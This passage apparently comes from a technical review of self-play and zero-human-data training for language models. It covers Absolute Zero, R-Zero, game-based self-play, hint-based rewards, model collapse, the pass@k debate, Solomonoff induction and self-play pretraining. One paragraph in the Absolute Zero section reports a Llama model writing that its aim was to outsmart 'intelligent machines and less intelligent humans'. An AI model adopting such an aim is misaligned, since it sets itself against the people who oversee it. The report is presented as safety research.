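Both formulas give no reward for trivial or impossible problems, from which the solver would learn nothing. Among the rest, Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems the solver can barely solve, while R-Zero favors those it solves half the time.

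Other systems filter problems by difficulty without rewarding the proposer. *Seed-Prover* (2025), another Lean prover, excludes problems that the model already proves more than a quarter of the time and adds easier variants of those that are too hard. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) had models write questions about long, made-up documents. They kept only the questions that the same model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which were 17.7% of the questions for one model and 13.1% for another. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a problem is worth solving, because the questions that a model always failed were often defective, for example when two documents contradicted each other.

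### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. Each score in the table is the average of the two subjects. The last column gives the best result they listed for the same starting model after reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After training on human problems |
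|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasised that their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human problems, but the two models had different starting points. When the starting point was the same, the models trained on human problems scored higher in two of the three cases. The results show that self-made problems can be about as useful as human ones, but not that they are better.

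The gains in mathematics are more surprising. The 7B Coder model practised only on programs, yet its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Other models that practised on human-written coding problems gained less than one point in mathematics on average.

The starting model also had a large effect. Llama gained only about three points, and among the Coder models, bigger ones gained more. Training the model to propose exercises mattered less. When only the solver was trained, the Qwen2.5-7B model still reached 45.4, 1.4 points below the full method, so most of the benefit came from practising on checked exercises.

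Zhao and colleagues also reported a safety concern. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage is weak evidence, but nobody had chosen the exercises the model was learning from, and the reward checked only its answers.

### R-Zero and majority votes

R-Zero uses two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. It has no verifier, so the Solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 48.2, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 53.7. Both scores were slightly higher than Absolute Zero's.

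A majority vote can correct occasional slips but not a mistake that the model usually makes. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among nine independent attempts will be right 73% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote will be right just 27% of the time. Training then usually rewards the wrong answer, so the model gives it more often, and the next vote is more likely to be wrong.

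An interpreter avoids this problem because its results do not depend on the model's predictions. Running a program can add information the model lacked, while a vote can only make the model's existing knowledge more consistent.

### Games for language models

Games offer another reward that does not depend on the model's own evaluation, because the rules determine who wins. In SPIRAL, a 2025 system, a language model plays against itself in text versions of three simple games: tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation over resources.

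The player who moves first often has an advantage, so winning from that side is not always a sign of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each game and each side, and subtracts it from each new result. If the first player averages +0.6 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a win scores +0.4 and a loss scores −1.6.

SPIRAL found that the skill carried over to reasoning problems outside the games, but three hand-written games soon limit what a model can learn. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore had language models write more. One model designed a game and another wrote the code inside a fixed template, which controlled the rewards and the hidden information. A third model then wrote the same game from its description alone, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games,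 which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants.

These games helped, but self-play accounted for little of the improvement. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games played by a model eight times its size, which raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Training on the larger model's play in just SPIRAL's three games raised the average to 60.6, so the 26 new games added about two points at that stage.

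Another approach trains a language model on lessons from a program that never saw human data. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained programs like MuZero on board games and turned records of their searches into written explanations, which listed the chosen move, an alternative and what each would lead to. After training on these explanations, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests. The language model still needed its human vocabulary to use what the game programs had learned.

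### From problems to whole environments

Many useful tasks take several steps, such as looking something up, using the result and recovering from an error. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes complete practice environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, updates it after every action, and determines when the task is finished. The same model then tries to complete the task.

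The model also writes a hint for each environment, and the designer's reward is the solver's success rate with the hint minus its success rate without it. If the solver succeeds 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the hint, the reward is 0.5. The reward is 0 for an impossible task, because the hint cannot help, and for an easy one, because the solver does not need it. A task beyond the solver's present ability can still earn a reward if the hint makes it solvable, whereas the solve-rate formulas above score it the same as an impossible task.

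Liu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks when trained with SPADE than when trained on the best fixed set of environments. The gains on two tests of tool use were 5.7 and 13.9 points. They found it important to give the designer documents from the kind of text used to train base models, because a model working only from its own knowledge has trouble setting challenges that go beyond that knowledge. SPADE therefore relies on human text both to train the base model and as a source of ideas for new challenges.

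### Writing that no program can check

No interpreter can tell whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is sensible. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, also use hints, but need no verifier or judge. One model writes a question q and a hint h, and another answers the question without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the second model sees the hint:

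δ = average over the answer's words of [log P(word | q) − log P(word | q, h)]

If the hint lowers the probability of each word from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. δ is small if the hint is useless or the model could already answer the question well. The first model gets a larger reward when δ is larger. The second model learns to prefer the answers it writes with the hint over those it writes without it.

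Huang and colleagues reported gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow open-ended instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. The weakness is that δ measures change rather than quality, so a persuasive but mistaken hint can also make the original answer look unlikely. Their mathematical guarantee depends on the hinted answer usually being better, which is close to what they would need to prove.

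*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside the model that sets the questions and the solver that answers them. If the judge never improved, it would eventually be unable to tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. To improve the judge without asking people, they construct pairs of answers in which one should be better. In some pairs, the solver's answer is preferred to one from the model that set the question, since only the solver is trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task is preferred to one written in a single attempt.

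J-Zero scored 8.0 points higher than earlier methods on open-ended tasks and 4.2 points higher on tasks with checkable answers. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two. But J-Zero's judge started as an existing reward model, a network already trained to predict which answers people prefer. By the definition used here, J-Zero's training therefore included human data from the beginning, despite the "zero data" in the paper's title.

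### How self-made training goes wrong

Language models that train on their own problems usually improve for a while and then stop. Yu and colleagues gave two reasons. The model's mistakes and biases reinforce themselves, as in the voting example, and its questions become less varied because its knowledge stays the same.

Loss of variety is hard to detect. R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero all penalise repetition by looking for shared wording, but a question about two trains and one about two cyclists may share few words and still require the same calculation. Li and colleagues used a stronger check for their games. They played similar games side by side with the same moves and rejected one of them if the results always matched.

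A small amount of human data can keep a model improving for longer. Yu and colleagues gave the Challenger a few human questions as examples and mixed some into the Solver's training. With about 11,600 human questions, the 8B model scored 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on all 232,000 questions in the same collection. The 4B model scored 50.7, well below the 54.3 of a 4B model trained on the full collection. Besides teaching facts, the few human examples kept the model from drifting toward a narrow range of questions.

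The results are worse when a model trains on its own output without any check. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The text deteriorated, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

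When each new language model trains only on text written by the last, rare material disappears first. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and each model writes a million documents to train the next. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents will mention the disease, in which case the next model and its successors never learn of it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that keeping the original human data and adding the generated text to it prevented model collapse.

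Model collapse is a poor argument against self-play with a verifier, because the verifier keeps out errors. AlphaProof, for example, learns from its own proofs only after Lean has accepted them. But a verifier does not preserve variety, so a prover can still end up finding the same kinds of proof repeatedly.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p,

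pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and training makes the model very good at the easy problem but also makes it stop using the approach that occasionally solved the hard one.

| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

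The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 256. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, coding and image problems, trained models did better when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models also already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models find answers more efficiently. Several of them had also worked on Absolute Zero, whose scores all come from one attempt per problem and so cannot show whether the model learned to solve new problems or only to find answers more efficiently.

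*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, supports their view. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with 29 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something already in the model. They did not help Llama models in the same way. Many of the gains described above come from Qwen models, so some may have the same cause.

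One reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on unfamiliar tasks such as logic puzzles, while the pass@128 score stayed the same or fell on some mathematics tests. Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks. Base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and more practice adds less where they can already produce many approaches.

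Another reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses at one question have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the base model's advantage on AIME disappeared. But guessing cannot explain the results on coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

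Pass@k is also a flawed measure of what a model can do, because the line between new ability and better reliability depends on how many attempts a researcher allows. With enough attempts, a program that plays random legal moves would eventually play a perfect game of Go, but AlphaGo Zero still learned something new. Yue and colleagues allowed hundreds of attempts, not trillions, so this objection applies less strongly to their result.

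The line is even less clear on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 100-step proof about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed about once in three. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore let a model prove something it could not have proved in practice before.

The self-play work of 2026 has not settled the dispute, partly because much of it reports single-attempt scores, as GameSmith does. Results on open problems are more informative. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved Fel's conjecture, an open research problem, and wrote the proof in Lean. It could not have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one. We can't tell from this result how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, since nobody knows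 how many attempts the base model would have needed. But when a verifier can check proofs, even a rare success can produce a new theorem, and the model can then learn from it.

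## Training from nothing on self-made data, 2024–2026

Absolute Zero could invent its own exercises because its base model had already trained on human text. A few researchers have asked what a model can learn if it starts from random parameters and never trains on anything people wrote. They wanted a general predictor, a model that predicts what comes next in any sequence, such as a sentence, a melody or a row of pixels, so they could not rely on the rules of one game.

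### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version in 1964. Suppose that an unknown program is printing a sequence of bits. Solomonoff's predictor considers every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and the rest vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights. The total weight behind a sequence x is

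M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The first has 2^5, or 32, times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives a 32/33 chance, about 97%, that the next bit is 0.

This predictor learns quickly. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if the shortest program that produces the sequence has N bits, the predictor makes fewer than N errors and is right from then on. Each time the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit are eliminated, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−N), the weight of the true program, so it can't be halved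 more than N times.

Researchers can only approximate this predictor, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can identify all the ones that run forever without printing anything more.

### Random programs as training data

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses an old joke about monkeys to explain one way to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. A monkey typing at random is more likely to produce the works of Shakespeare on a computer than on a typewriter, because on a computer it only has to type a program that prints them, and the patterns in language make such a program shorter than the works themselves. If the monkey types random bits, its chance of typing a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), which is the weight Solomonoff gives that program. Researchers can therefore run random programs and train a network to predict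 their output. With enough data and a large enough network, its predictions should approach Solomonoff's.

Bloem argues that computation can turn random bits into useful training data because it adds structure, which training data needs. Computation cannot add information to the bits, but more information does not make data better for learning, since pure noise contains the most information and is useless for it. AlphaZero is a similar case, since the rules of chess fit on a page but a network can take a day to learn what follows from them.

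Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of random programs, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. The networks' accuracy rose only slightly on 15 tasks that were not in the training data, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Random programs can in principle print a picture of a cow or a chess program, but they almost never do, and the researchers acknowledge that their data need not favour the tasks people care about.

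Bloem used random neural networks in place of random programs. He fed random characters through one network, fed some of the results through further networks, and trained a transformer on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The transformer then predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code, none of which it had trained on. It did better than a simple statistical model that counts which characters tend to follow which in the same passage, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. But it did worse than the simple model on most of the artificial tests. One of these repeated six random bits in reverse order, a pattern that a truly universal predictor would have learned quickly. Bloem calls "universal" a slight overstatement for his method.

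A mathematical result helps explain such failures. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that come close to Solomonoff's without matching it. Suppose that such a predictor's average performance falls short of the ideal by η bits, and that the shortest program for some source has K bits. Leaving out constants, its total error on that source can be as large as

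K + η · 2^K

If η is 0.001, the second term is about 1 for a source of 10 bits and about a million for a source of 30 bits. The extra error averaged over all sources with Solomonoff's weights is at most about η. A network can therefore do well on average and still do very badly on one complicated source. The real world is presumably a very complicated source, so good average performance on random programs is weak evidence that a network would do well on it.

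### Mathematics from axioms alone

Mathematics is a natural place to try learning from nothing, because its results follow from axioms. AlphaProof trained on human text and proofs before it practised. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a much smaller system that started with a random network and the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory.

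An untrained network writes gibberish. Minimo avoids this by listing the symbols that may legally come next, so the network can only write well-formed statements. It also lists the legal steps at each point in a proof. In each of five rounds, the network proposed 200 conjectures, tried to prove each one with a tree search, and trained on the results. The system sorted the proved conjectures by difficulty and taught the network to write more of the hard ones.

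At first the network could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, but a failed search can still produce training data. For example, if the network conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0, the search fails but may prove that 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then trains on the search as a successful proof of that statement. Without this step, the network soon proposed only easy conjectures.

Poesia and colleagues tested the system on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of a game that teaches arithmetic proofs. It solved more of both as training went on, although it had not trained on any of them. Its longest proofs of its own group theory conjectures grew from four steps to nine.

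Minimo's conjectures became longer but not deeper. Among its group theory conjectures, the one with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so a student would see at once that both sides equal e. Minimo also proves everything directly from the axioms, while mathematicians build on earlier theorems. Poesia and colleagues see this as a main obstacle, because a proof that can't use earlier theorems can be exponentially longer. Minimo shows that a network can start learning mathematics from axioms alone, but it remains far below the level of a mathematician.

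### A generator that learns which programs to write

Random programs mostly produce dull output, and a program that taught the model something early in training may be useless later. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, therefore trained a second network to choose the programs. Both networks are transformers of the same design, and both start with random parameters. Each round has four steps:

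1. The *generator* writes a batch of short programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds, along with slightly altered copies of ones that earned a high reward.
2. A *universal machine*, which could run any program at all if it had unlimited time and memory, runs each program and records its output as a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).
3. The *learner* predicts each byte from the ones before it, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct bytes more likely.
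4. The generator receives a reward for each program, which is higher if the output extends what the learner has recently been learning.

The machine has a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and it works on one cell at a time. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations of them. One program that the generator wrote is `+[.++]`:

- `+` adds 1 to the current cell, which starts at 0.
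- `[` begins a loop that repeats for as long as the cell is not 0.
- `.` prints the number in the cell, which is 1 the first time.
- `++` adds 2 to the cell.
- `]` sends the machine back to the start of the loop.

The output is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After 255 the count wraps around to 1, so the cell never reaches 0 and the machine has to cut the program off. The learner receives only the numbers. To predict them, it has to infer that each is 2 more than the last, a pattern that also appears in many sequences that didn't come from programs of this kind.

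Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner predicts poorly, but saw that this would favour noise. The machine's language includes an instruction that reads a random byte, so a program that prints random bytes is as hard to predict as any program can be. The learner could train on its output forever without improving, while the generator kept receiving the maximum reward.

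They rewarded the generator for output that pushes the learner in a direction in which it has already been moving:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ Δθ⟩|

Here the gradient ∇L(y) measures how the learner's error on the output y changes with each of its parameters. Δθ is the difference between the learner's current parameters and those it had halfway through its training so far. P rescales each parameter as the training procedure does, and the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results.

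Suppose the learner has only two parameters and P makes no difference. In the second half of training, the first parameter has changed by 2 and the second has not changed. An output with gradient (0.5, 0) gets a reward of 0.5 × 2 = 1. An output with gradient (0, 0.5) gets no reward because it affects only the unchanged parameter. An output the learner has mastered gets almost no reward because its gradient is near zero. Random bytes also produce gradients, but these point in no consistent direction, so they should match the learner's recent progress only by accident.

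Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale, and the explanation for why it works is partly a guess. For example, they take the absolute value, so an output that pushes the learner backward along its recent path scores as high as one that pushes it forward. Removing the absolute value slightly improved results on text and slightly worsened them on most other data.

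### What the learner could predict

Cowsik and colleagues measured the learner's error in bits per byte on data that neither network had trained on. A model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability scores 8, and lower scores are better. The table shows results for a learner with one million parameters. For the middle column, the system shuffled the rewards among the programs, so a program's reward no longer depended on its own output.

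| Test data | Random programs, no generator | Generator with shuffled rewards | Generator with real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Computer code in C | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Audio | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A score of 5.34 on text means the model typically gave the correct byte a probability of about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 256 for a blind guess. That is striking for a model trained only on the output of tiny programs, but it is still a long way from predicting English well.

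The DNA score is less impressive than it looks. The file uses only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, and long stretches are in the same case. A predictor that gives the eight symbols equal probability scores 3. One that also tracks the current case scores about 2, without using any patterns in the genetic sequence.

The middle column shows that the generator with shuffled rewards still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on text, and just over a third on photographs. The real reward helped on every kind of data except random bytes, where no improvement is possible. But some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from reusing and altering old programs.

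Error continued to fall as Cowsik and colleagues used more computing, C, and larger models. It followed the curve

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is the level at which the error would eventually stop falling. For web text α was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in computing removed about 25% of the remaining distance to E. Published values of α for models that train on real text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This does not make self-play a better way to learn text than reading it, because α only describes how quickly the error approaches its floor, and without real text the floor is higher.

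Models trained on random programs alone improved much more slowly. Training on random grammars, which are sets of rules for building long strings out of smaller parts, as English builds sentences out of phrases, worked better. Grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, while self-play did better on images, music, audio and speech. At least at this scale, building in the knowledge that language has nested parts therefore helped more with text and code than anything the generator had found by itself.

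The learner could also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Given enough examples, it almost always succeeded at reversing a string or looking up an entry in a list of pairs. In another test, each example was two numbers and their sum. The learner first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight it also got the first four right. Models trained on random programs learned almost none of these tasks, and models trained on grammars did well only on the lookup task.

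By round 256, the generator had written a program that multiplies by 3 each time, printing 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. By round 512, it had written programs for sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and for quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs at random and found none of these, only sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Nobody has tested whether training on such sequences is what helps the learner predict music or text.

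All these models are tiny by current standards, and nothing in the results comes close to human-level language or knowledge. The largest model has fewer than 25 million parameters, and none can use more than 4,096 bytes of context. The separation from human data is also not quite complete, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the lowest error on web text and DNA. Human text therefore influenced how the models trained, although no parameter was updated on it.

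### Universal structure and contingent information

To explain why practice on programs helps with text at all, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns into two parts. *Universal structure* means patterns that many different sources share, such as repetition, counting and parts nested inside other parts. Contingent information is specific to one world or one set of data. They write the error as

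L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has received, and D_u the amount of universal structure. A, B, C and the exponents are constants, and E is the error that would remain if all three were unlimited. C and α have different meanings here than in the previous formula.

Suppose that E is 1 bit, the contingent term is 2 bits, the universal term is 3 bits, and the model is so large that its own term hardly matters. The error starts at 6 bits. Self-play can increase D_u, which reduces the universal term toward zero, but it leaves D_c unchanged, so self-play alone cannot bring the error below 3 bits. Only data from the world in question can remove the 2 contingent bits.

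A model therefore could not learn the date of a battle from any amount of self-play. The generator could write a program that prints "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066", but a program that prints 1067 instead is just as short, and nothing inside the machine favours either one. The meanings of words are conventions, like the side of the road people drive on, so a model has to get them from people in some form. Other contingent information need not come from people, since a camera, for example, can show what a dog looks like.

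The equation is a proposal, and nobody has measured D_c or D_u separately. Cowsik and colleagues support it by pointing out that error falls about as quickly with self-play as with ordinary training on real data. They cautiously take this as a sign that universal structure accounts for much of what models learn in ordinary training. The match is suggestive but loose. For DNA, their exponent is 0.435, while published values are between 0.01 and 0.06. The equation also treats the two parts as independent, although knowing some words probably makes it easier to notice grammar. The weaker claim, that some information has to come from outside, does not depend on the equation.

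If the division is roughly right, self-made data should be most useful as preparation for real data. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a self-play model on real audio, photographs and text. Not counting the computing spent on self-play, the model needed 35% less audio data and 28% less image data than one that started from random parameters, though the difference in error had become small by the end. *Procedural Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on training with abstract data, also found that the benefits of such data persist after further training on real tasks.

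A model can also get contingent information from its prompt. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a different randomly built system of equations, so the model could not memorise a "language" and had to work out each new one from the beginning of the sequence. They then gave it Wikipedia articles in six real languages without changing its parameters. After a million bytes, its error was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The model also learned to count from examples, and it compressed source code, music and speech better than the standard compression program gzip.

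This model predicted text much better than the small self-play models did, but the experiments tested different things. The self-play models had at most 4,096 bytes of context, whereas a million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, or roughly two novels. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also designed the artificial sequences themselves and chose the training settings based on how well the model did on real languages. Their model started without human data, but it could predict English only after reading a large amount of it.

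The same model shows how far trained networks still are from Solomonoff's ideal. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so the ideal predictor would soon get every digit right. After a million digits, the model still predicted them no better than chance.

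## Whether learning from people limits a system, 2024–2026

The models that learned without human data are tiny, while the most capable general models of 2026 were first trained on human text. Researchers disagree about whether starting this way limits a model. Some expect such models to level off near the best of what people already know. Others think they can go far beyond their sources. Both sides have found much to argue about in the mathematics that AI models produced in 2026.

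### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from people limits a system. They granted that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities, but thought it unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in any existing human data. They also thought that developers had nearly used up the best sources of human data, and that a fixed method of generating extra data would soon fall behind the model learning from it. An agent that learns from its own experience avoids this problem, since its experience changes as it improves.

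Silver and Sutton also objected to the way developers reward models. Developers often ask experts to rate a model's answers, which the two call "prejudgement" because the expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it. They believe this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, since the model cannot discover a good strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Suppose experts who read two cake recipes score the first 7 out of 10 and the second 4, but people who eat the cakes score them 6 and 9. Training on the experts' scores steers the model toward the worse cake, and further training reinforces the error.

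A *grounded* reward measures what happens after the agent acts, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate. It can still come from a person. The scores from people who ate the cakes are grounded, but they are also judgements, so they count as human data as defined here. Silver and Sutton therefore object mainly to opinions about untried plans, rather than to human data in general. They suggest letting a user's satisfaction adjust which measurements count, so that a little human data guides a lot of independent learning.

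Silver and Sutton also worried that a model trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the writing of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. Without such tests, they wrote, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

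They acknowledged that learning in simulators with precise rewards, as programs such as AlphaZero did, never extended to open-ended problems, which is a weakness in their own position. AI systems got their breadth from human text.

Sutton was blunter in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year, and called large language models a dead end. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal by which to judge whether it said the right thing. This describes a base model well, but not one trained further with a proof checker, because that model has a goal and gets feedback on whether it has reached it.

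### How much human text is left

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. They expected developers to be training on all of it by some year between 2026 and 2032. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. If training sets doubled in size every year, they would reach the full 300 trillion in a little over four years.

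Genewein and colleagues agree that models are growing faster than the supply of new text. Images, sound and especially video would last longer, but people cannot produce those fast enough either. They suggest training each model on answers that the previous one found using extra computation, in a loop similar to AlphaZero's. They think this could keep the shortage from stopping progress, though it might still slow it.

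A shortage of text is different from a limit on how capable text can make a model. A developer who runs out can no longer improve a model by adding more of the same, but the shortage doesn't determine how good the model already is or what it could learn from another source.

### A model that had read only pre-Newtonian books

A deeper worry is that human text comes already divided into human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this the *abstraction barrier*. He hypothesizes that computation alone cannot discover a basic new concept, and that some agent has to experience the physical world and decide which of its features deserve a symbol. Current models absorb and recombine symbols that people have chosen, so their advantage over people might come entirely from speed and memory.

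To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with all the scientific content dating from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If they are right, rapid progress on tests shows that models are mastering what people already know how to state and check, and progress may slow once the models have mastered it.

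The conclusion about relativity is plausible, but the thought experiment doesn't separate missing concepts, such as force, from missing observations. Nobody before Newton had measured the spectrum of hydrogen or the speed of light in moving apparatus, so no reasoner, even a human genius, could have known from the same texts which physics those measurements would support. The thought experiment also compares one model with a whole scientific community working for more than two centuries.

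A fairer version would involve a discovery whose evidence had already been written down. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses largely by studying Tycho Brahe's records of where Mars had appeared in the sky. Researchers could test whether a language model can make the same discovery from those records.

Historians and economists in Zurich have made a start by training a family of models called Ranke-4B from scratch on old texts, including one version whose texts stop at 1913. They built the models to show how people of the time wrote and thought. At four billion parameters, the models are far too small to test the barrier, since nobody would expect even a modern model of that size to discover relativity.

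A 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, comes closer. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces it output did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of solar systems led to different wrong formulas. The model had learned to predict orbits without forming the concept that explains them. This supports Lerchner's hypothesis, though only for one small model trained only on orbits. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing the law of gravity, which Newton later found.

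### How an imitator can beat its sources

The abstraction barrier is about new concepts, but a model can perform better than the people it copies. Suppose three chess advisers each have one weakness. The table shows which of them pick the right move in each of three equally common kinds of position.

| | Opening | Middle game | Ending | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Wrong | Right | Right | 67% |
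| Adviser B | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% |
| Adviser C | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% |
| Majority vote | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

The vote is perfect because no two advisers make the same mistake. If their mistakes were random instead, with each adviser right 70% of the time, a majority would be right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three went wrong in the same positions, the vote would be no better than one of them.

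Training a language model on all three advisers' games can have the same effect as such a vote. The model learns that in an opening two of them play the right move and one plays a wrong one. If it picks moves in those proportions, it is only as good as a randomly chosen adviser. But developers can make it favour the most probable move by lowering a setting called the *temperature*, T. The model then picks each move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the move's original probability. At T = 0.5 the right move's share rises from 67% to 80%, and at T = 0.1 it is 99.9%.

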